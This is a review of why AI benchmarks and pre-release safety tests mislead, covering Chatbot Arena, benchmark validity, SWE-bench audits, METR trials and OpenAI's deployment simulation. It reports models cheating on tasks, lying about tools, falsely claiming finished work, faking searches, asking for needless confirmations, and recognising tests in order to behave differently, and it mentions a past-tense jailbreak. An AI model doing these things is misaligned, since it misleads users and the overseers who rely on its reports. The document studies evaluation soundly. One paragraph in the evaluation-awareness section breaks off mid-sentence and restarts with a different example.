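
The test used an α of 50, but the real user had an α of 5, so the test underestimated how far the system would change the user. Across 100,000 values of ω, the test score and the real score had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the ω with the highest test score (61,099) had a real score of 986, while the best available real score was 56,539.

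El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that tests on fixed datasets are inadequate for systems of this kind. A fixed dataset is an even worse guide than their test, because recorded users don't change at all, as if α were infinite. They admit that the example is not compelling evidence about real systems. The scoring formula accounts for much of the enormous gap, because one nearly perfect recommendation can be worth more than a hundred mediocre ones. Their "real" score also counts users as satisfied when the content matches what the system has taught them to like, so it leaves out any harm from the change in taste itself.

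### Chatbot Arena

AI developers respond to metrics too, and for several years one of the most visible was Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and could choose which results to publish. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

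The site's operators disputed parts of the paper. They said that any developer could submit several versions and that the ranking shows only the score of the version a company releases.

How far that answers the criticism depends on why the chosen version scored well. If luck alone gives the scores of 27 equally good versions a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release will remove that error. But a company can also learn from private tests what voters like. If voters favour long, cheerful answers, a version tuned to that taste will keep its high score however many people vote, and its users may be no better served. In April 2025 Meta's highly ranked entry turned out to be an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the downloadable Llama 4 model, which ranked far lower. The operators said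 that Meta should have made this clearer, and they tightened their rules.

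## Benchmark scores and results in real work

Meta had tuned its Arena entry for conversation, but a score can mislead even when no developer has tried to raise it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People infer from a high score that a model has an ability, such as reasoning or programming, and then infer from the ability that the model will be useful at work. The first inference depends on premise 1, and the second can depend on any of the others. Regulators make the same inferences. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that regulators will use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act.

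### Construct, content and predictive validity

Psychologists have long tested for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they ask several questions to judge whether a test is valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies these questions to tests of language models.

- *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability, or construct, that the test is meant to measure. The benchmark GSM8K uses school mathematics problems to measure multi-step reasoning. If models passed it by remembering answers from their training data, its construct validity would be low.
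- *Content validity* is the degree to which the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils take without a calculator, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. As a test of mathematics in general, it leaves out sums with large numbers, which language models find hard.
- *Predictive validity* is the degree to which scores predict later performance. A medical exam has it for chatbots if those with higher marks go on to give patients better advice.

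A test can lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the skill its name suggests. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) warns that models can answer questions about a set of illustrated medical cases from the journal JAMA using only the text. A high score on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a test to measure an ability. Some hold that the ability must exist inside the model and cause the score, others that the evidence only has to justify how people use the score. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers a third view, proposed by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, that a term like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other abilities and with simple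 tasks. Benchmark designers would have to write down this network first, then check whether the scores fit it. If a reasoning benchmark correlated no better with other reasoning tests than with a vocabulary test, for example, it would be hard to defend the claim that it measures reasoning. Freiesleben suggests starting from a well-supported theory of human abilities, though he accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a language model.

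### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and their colleagues studied how benchmark designers deal with validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, the experts answered 21 questions about the ability being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

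| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost every article had at least one weakness. Nearly half of the definitions were for contested ideas, such as harmlessness, and 38.2% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

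The missing statistics matter most when models have similar scores. A model that gets 80% of 500 questions right has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points just from the choice of questions. A lead of one or two points on such a test may be luck, and many announcements of a new best model are based on leads of that size.

Reviewers who coded the same article often disagreed. On a sample of 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also counted only what the articles reported, and a benchmark with no published evidence of validity may still be good. The review shows that buyers usually have little basis for judging whether a benchmark is good, but it doesn't show that most benchmarks are bad.

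### Ability or model size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tries to estimate from benchmark scores how far the benchmarks measure distinct abilities. Psychologists do this with human test scores by using *latent factor models*, which explain why scores on many tests correlate in terms of a few hidden abilities. When researchers apply these methods to language models' scores, one dominant factor tends to appear, and Kearns argues that it mostly reflects the model's size.

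If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with model size and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A factor analysis that leaves out size would show a strong shared "ability", even though the two scores would be unrelated among models of the same size.

Computer scientists have a different tool, the *scaling law*, which predicts a model's performance from its size. According to Kearns, the versions that extract abilities from benchmark scores ignore measurement error, so they fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. His *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches:

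1. A model's size helps to predict several hidden abilities.
2. Those abilities predict its benchmark scores, with an allowance for error in each score.

Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to public scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. His model explained the scores better than the latent factor model, after allowing for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law model.

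A benchmark has a good claim to construct validity if its scores depend strongly on the intended ability and on little else. Checking for this is a real improvement on judging a benchmark by its name, but the check compares benchmarks only with each other. If they all leave out something that matters at work, such as coping with a confused customer, analysing their scores won't reveal the gap.

### Chatbots that know medicine and people who ask them

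Language models had difficulty coping with confused users in a randomised study of medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Some participants had to consult one of three language models, while a control group used their normal methods at home, mostly internet searches.

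| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

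Information was lost at two points. First, in 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and the models' answers included a relevant condition less often than when the models had the full scenario. Second, participants were only slightly better at picking out correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models' answers contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions participants finally listed were correct. Sometimes the model's advice was at fault. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

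The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did, and in several cases a MedQA score above 80% corresponded to a participant score below 20%. Tests in which a language model played the patient didn't predict the results well either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than the participants did.

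The comparison with MedQA can't settle whether models with better MedQA scores help people more, because it compares results across scenarios and includes only three models. Some scenarios also had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus), which makes their scores noisy and weakens any correlation. The drop from the models' own results to the participants' results is much firmer evidence, though it was measured with models from 2024 and invented cases of illness. The researchers expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

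### Benchmarks and clinical readiness

In *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that hospitals should use benchmarks to find promising models but justify relying on one with prospective studies, which follow a system in use. They note that many health AI systems with high accuracy on stored records failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores benefited patients.

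A program with a lower benchmark score can get more patients treated, as a hypothetical example shows. One program detects 95% of cases of an eye disease but sends its results by post, and half of the patients it detects never come back for treatment. Another detects only 85% but gives the result on the spot, and 90% of the patients it detects get treated. Of 1,000 people with the disease, the first program leads to treatment for 475 and the second for 765. The first would still rank higher on a benchmark of eye photographs, which correctly measures detection but not whether patients get treated.

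Such cases show that the ranking is not stable. They are weaker evidence that benchmark scores are uninformative, because hospitals mostly try programs that already scored well, and a narrow range of scores weakens the correlation with real-world results.

Opinions differ on whether better benchmarks could close the gap. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should...*, 2025) argue that researchers can and should test medical benchmarks for construct validity. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap to unstated assumptions, for example that a patient will describe the problem clearly in a single message. A benchmark can avoid that assumption by using realistic conversations, but the paper argues that no benchmark can verify others, such as the assumption that the outcome it scores resembles the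 one patients care about. Checking that requires measuring the outcome patients care about, in the kind of study that Zhang and colleagues ask for.

### Code that passes the tests

Programming should be better suited to benchmarks, because a computer can run the code. SWE-bench Verified has been one of the most widely used programming benchmarks. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its code change passes the project's tests.

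Passing the tests is a lower standard than the one projects apply. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers did not know who had written each change. As a consistency check, they also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every model's approval rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

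Some rejected changes were badly written, while some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found that GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models. A company choosing between the two by score alone would have missed this difference (premise 3).

The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. METR does not claim that the agents were unable to meet the maintainers' standards, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. It found weak signs that maintainer approval was improving more slowly than the scores, but these mostly disappeared when it included only the best models of their time.

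The tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce original human fixes, evidently because the fixes were in their training data. A model that has memorised the original fix will pass even where the tests may reject other correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed".

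OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI reports that leading models' scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, the audit found serious flaws in about 30% of those problems, including tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. If no model could pass a flawed problem, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best model must therefore have passed at least a third of the flawed problems, so the flaws did not simply lower every score by the same amount. OpenAI's own models are scored on both benchmarks, so outside audits are desirable too, but OpenAI had little to gain from discrediting a test it had recommended.

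### Developers who were slower than they thought

Most companies buy a coding model to save their developers' time, which neither benchmark measures. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, measured it in a randomised trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The measure was

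change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

AI made the developers' work take 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected it to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%. At the time, the best models could solve roughly half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The researchers warned against applying the result to other developers or later models, since these developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects had very high standards.

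METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

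When developers hold back tasks where AI helps a lot, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on six tasks out of ten and 50% on the other four, and all ten would take equally long without it. The true saving is 23%, but if a developer submits only the first six, the measured saving is 5%. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, and it is hard to time someone who works on one task while an agent works on another. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding up these developers by early 2026, but cannot say by how much. The first trial's design stopped working because the developers had changed their habits, much as the Bank of England's equations failed when the banks changed theirs.

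Companies often count code instead of timing developers. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write longer code for the same function, or developers may split one piece of work into several. In 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity far more than it had raised software releases or downloads. The gain shrinks at each step from code to release to use, so an increase in code is weak evidence of an increase in use.

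*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a similar pattern in data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers got more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. Faros did not assign AI at random, so teams that adopted it may have differed in other ways.

### One model and three time horizons

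METR also summarises a model's abilities with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust.

To see how a scoring rule can have such a large effect, suppose a model attempts tasks of four lengths, 20 times each.

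| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 hours | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 hours | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 40 hours | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The model succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks if cheating counts as failure, on 20-hour tasks (7 of 14) if the evaluator excludes attempts that involved cheating, and on 40-hour tasks if cheating counts as success. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the rate causes a large change in the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

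The right way to score cheating depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Someone deciding whether to hand over real work should count cheating as failure, because the work would not get done. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated gives an estimate of what it could do if it never cheated, but this assumes it would have done as well on those attempts as on the rest. That is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. Counting cheating as success makes sense only if the shortcut would also be acceptable at work.

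### What rising scores are evidence for

The strongest evidence in favour of benchmarks is that a model that does well on one usually does well on others, including tests that different people built for different purposes. Kearns describes work from 2024 that compressed a collection of scores into a few numbers and used them to predict performance on new tasks. This would not work if scores were mostly noise or the result of tricks specific to one test. Despite its findings about SWE-bench Verified, METR says that people can still use benchmarks to compare models.

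Kearns also argues that many imperfect benchmarks together can give a better estimate than any one of them, because their errors average out. This works for errors that are independent, such as a wrong answer key in one test. If each of k benchmarks has an error of variance v, and the errors correlate with each other at c, the variance of the average error is

v × [c + (1 − c)/k].

With c = 0.3, averaging ten benchmarks reduces the variance to 37% of v, and averaging a thousand still leaves it above 30%. Errors that all the benchmarks share, such as those from giving the model a clear and complete question, do not average out.

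The shared rise in scores supports the claim that a model far ahead on many benchmarks is more capable in general than one far behind, and will probably beat it on a similar new test. It gives much weaker support for choosing between two models with nearly equal scores. Claims about one particular ability also get much weaker support, because most of the shared rise may come from model size. A hospital can't use it to predict how many patients will get the right advice, and a company can't use it to predict how many hours it will save, since those depend on people and procedures that the benchmarks leave out. The shared rise can also make a score harder to interpret. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that scores on AI safety benchmarks also correlate strongly with general capability, so a model may get a better safety score just by being more capable.

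## Safety tests and behaviour after release

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to forecast how often it will misbehave in use. Developers usually test models with prompts written by people or other models, or with real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The results may be poor forecasts for three main reasons.

One reason safety tests can miss problems that appear after release is that they cover only the behaviours developers thought to test. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o.

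Difficult prompts are unrepresentative of real messages. Suppose they make up one in 10,000 real messages. Model A fails on 10% of them and never on ordinary messages, so it misbehaves about once in 100,000 messages. Model B fails on only 5% of the difficult prompts, but also on one ordinary message in 20,000, so it misbehaves about 5.5 times in 100,000. A test with only difficult prompts would rank B as the safer model.

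The third reason is *evaluation awareness*. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-initiated review, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the real world. In one study it cites, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another, people got round a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. According to the report, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The report gives no overall figure for the size of the gap, and the only way to measure it is to make a forecast before release and check it afterwards.

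### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI, made and checked such forecasts. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
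2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies with an automated audit for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, have another model grade the replies, and record the rates as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven categories concerned harmful content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others concerned deceiving the user, for example by inventing search results. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but froze the GPT-5.4 forecast before they looked at the real rates.

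They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts were available for nine of the content categories. The other method assumed that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the previous one.

### Forecasts of direction and of rate

In the nine categories with challenging prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

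Three of the six cases the challenging prompts got wrong were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts, so the prompts showed no change. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in 9, both little better than chance.

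A forecast of whether a rate will rise or fall compares the simulated rates of two models, so an error that affects both in the same way cancels out. Such an error remains in a forecast of the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change would also have given a median error of about a factor of 1.5. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

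| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

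In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast of how common this would be was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

To compare the methods over all 20 categories, the researchers used the loss

−[k × ln p + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)] / n,

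where p is the forecast rate and k of the n real replies showed the behaviour. A lower loss is better. The simulation had a lower loss than the assumption of no change in 11 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The researchers had predicted that it would be lower, and their test gave no support for this (p = 0.66).

Without calculator hacking, the two averages would have been nearly equal. The loss also gives far more weight to common behaviours. A forecast for made-up facts that was 2.5 times too low added about 40 times as much to the loss as a forecast for extremist content that was 3.5 times too low. The average is therefore a poor measure of how well the method forecasts rare but serious behaviour.

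The simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, the researchers selected these categories for that change, so the assumption of no change was bound to be wrong by at least that factor in all 11. The simulation had the smaller error in only 3 of the other 9 categories. Developers don't know before release which rates will change, so they can't use the simulation only where it does better.

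The comparison with challenging prompts changed as Williams and colleagues revised their work, and they report the results at each stage. They registered a first forecast before GPT-5.4's release, improved the simulator afterwards, and registered a second forecast the day before they looked at the real rates. Later they found two errors in the data for the simpler methods, both of which had favoured the simulation.

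| Forecast | Lower loss than challenging prompts | p | Lower loss than no change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 7 of 9 | 0.13 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| After improving the simulator | 8 of 9 | 0.006 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| After correcting the errors | 6 of 9 | 0.047 | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

The only forecast made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. The researchers caution against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

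### What a correlation of 0.91 shows

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where an error by a factor of two counts the same for rare and common behaviours. This is less impressive than it sounds because the real rates varied so widely. GPT-5.4's ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and any method that reflects how much more common made-up facts are than extremist content will have a high correlation.

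The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change. Most of this correlation comes from differences unrelated to the choice between models, just as traffic produced most of the correlation between speed and punctuality for the driving programs.

Dividing the forecast and the real rate by GPT-5.2's rate removes the differences between categories and leaves the predicted and real changes. The logarithms of these changes correlate at about 0.39, or about 0.73 if calculator hacking is excluded. With 20 categories, a correlation of 0.39 could easily arise by chance. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because any random error in GPT-5.2's rate shifts the predicted and real changes in the same direction.

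The simulation is more useful for behaviours that have no measured rate in earlier models. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so the previous model's record would not have revealed it. The researchers later found the behaviour when they ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Where the errors came from

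A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulator differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on conversations from its own release. For any behaviour, let F be the forecast, which used conversations with GPT-5.2, let S be the simulated rate with GPT-5.4's own conversations, and let A be the real rate. Then

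F/A = (F/S) × (S/A).

F and S use the same model and simulator, so F/S is the error from using old conversations. S and A use conversations from the same release, so S/A is the error from the simulator. The two errors can cancel out. If using old conversations halves the rate and the simulator doubles it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

Williams and colleagues found that the simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The simulator must therefore have produced calculator hacking at least eight times too rarely. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and say they have since fixed this.

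This result is better for developers than the opposite would have been, because they can improve a simulator before release but can't collect future conversations. However, the analysis covers only one change between two similar models. A new tool or a new kind of user could change the conversations much more, and the researchers warn against applying their results to such changes.

The rates also varied while a single model was in use, and for the typical category they varied more than they changed from one model to the next. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods. The forecast for GPT-5.4 used conversations from December and January to predict rates in March, and the researchers think more recent conversations might have worked better.

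### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make a test misleading even if its prompts cover everything in the right proportions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations when it recognises a test and in 1% when it doesn't. If it identifies 90% of test conversations as tests, and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, it will misbehave in

A model can behave unsafely more often after release than in testing, even if its rate for each kind of conversation stays the same. Suppose it behaves unsafely in 0.1% of one kind of conversation and 1% of another. If the first kind makes up 90% of test conversations but only 5% of real ones, and the second kind makes up the rest, the model behaves unsafely in 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19% of test conversations and 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 0.96% of real ones.

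A second model that misbehaves in 0.5% of conversations of either kind would look worse in the test and be better in use.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. They also had other copies search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour, and for any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it, which they call *metagaming*.

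| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a test of behaviour | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developers' wishes) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench, programming | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
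| AIME, mathematics | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

By all three measures, the simulated conversations were much closer to real ones than the tests of behaviour were. The separate copy mostly recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from noticing one while it works. The AIME questions were almost always recognisable as tests, but the model's reasoning rarely mentioned how it would be graded. The other two columns depend on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss any awareness it didn't write down. The results are good evidence that replaying conversations removes most of the cues that reveal a test. They don't show how far those cues had distorted earlier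 forecasts, because the study didn't measure how much more often the model would have misbehaved in the older tests if it had not recognised them.

### Behaviour too rare to appear

Released models receive more messages, and more varied ones, than any test contains. As *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out, a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can therefore still occur after release. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, the probability of seeing it at least once in n of them is

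1 − (1 − p)^n.

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion real conversations. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in some 700,000 replies. The audit's results can't confirm this assumption, because they don't show behaviours that the audit missed.

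The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. If 0.1% of conversations are risky, the overall failure rate is 0.001 times the rate in risky conversations plus 0.999 times the rate in the others. A developer could use a large sample to measure the rate in risky conversations without exaggerating its contribution to the overall rate. But this requires knowing which conversations are risky, and old conversations may not trigger failures that a new tool makes possible.

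### Simulating tools

Simulation is harder when a model acts as an agent with tools. A programming agent may run hundreds of commands, each of which depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the commands' results.

They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a programming agent. The second model could consult the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, it would wrongly pick the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of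 these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the second model had all of them.

The test depends on how well the third model finds differences, and a convincing simulation can still get the rate of misbehaviour wrong. It is more directly relevant that GPT-5.4's simulated rates were close to its real rates among employees. The researchers' simulation of its successor, GPT-5.5, forecast more misbehaviour in most categories, but the study has no real GPT-5.5 rates to check this against. The original record is also less helpful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is probably when developers most need a warning.

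### Checks by outsiders

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication. The method needs recent private conversations, which only the company that runs a model has. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, developers who build on its models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let the company use their data to improve models. Misbehaviour may be more or less common in the excluded conversations.

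A model also graded the replies before and after release. If it misses half of all hateful replies, it will do so in both the forecast and the real data, and the two will still agree. Close agreement is therefore evidence that the simulation reproduces the grader's results, but not that those results are correct. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one score for hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its own rules allow.

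Researchers without access to private data can replay public conversations instead. WildChat is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, from users who agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Replaying the public chats also correctly predicted, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would do better in a category, compared with 50% for guessing.

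*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates in the public chats and the real rates. This figure has the same weakness as the 0.91, because it also combines rare and common behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll therefore also ranked the models within each category, and these rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 with the real rankings. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the others, which is unsurprising because about two thirds of the chats had at most two user messages.

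Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the chats using 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For 11 of these models, they could compare the results with scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings correlated at 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because everyday chats reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults such as making things up. Tests that agree can also both be poor forecasts, so nobody can tell whether this ranking holds after release until the other companies publish real rates from their own products.
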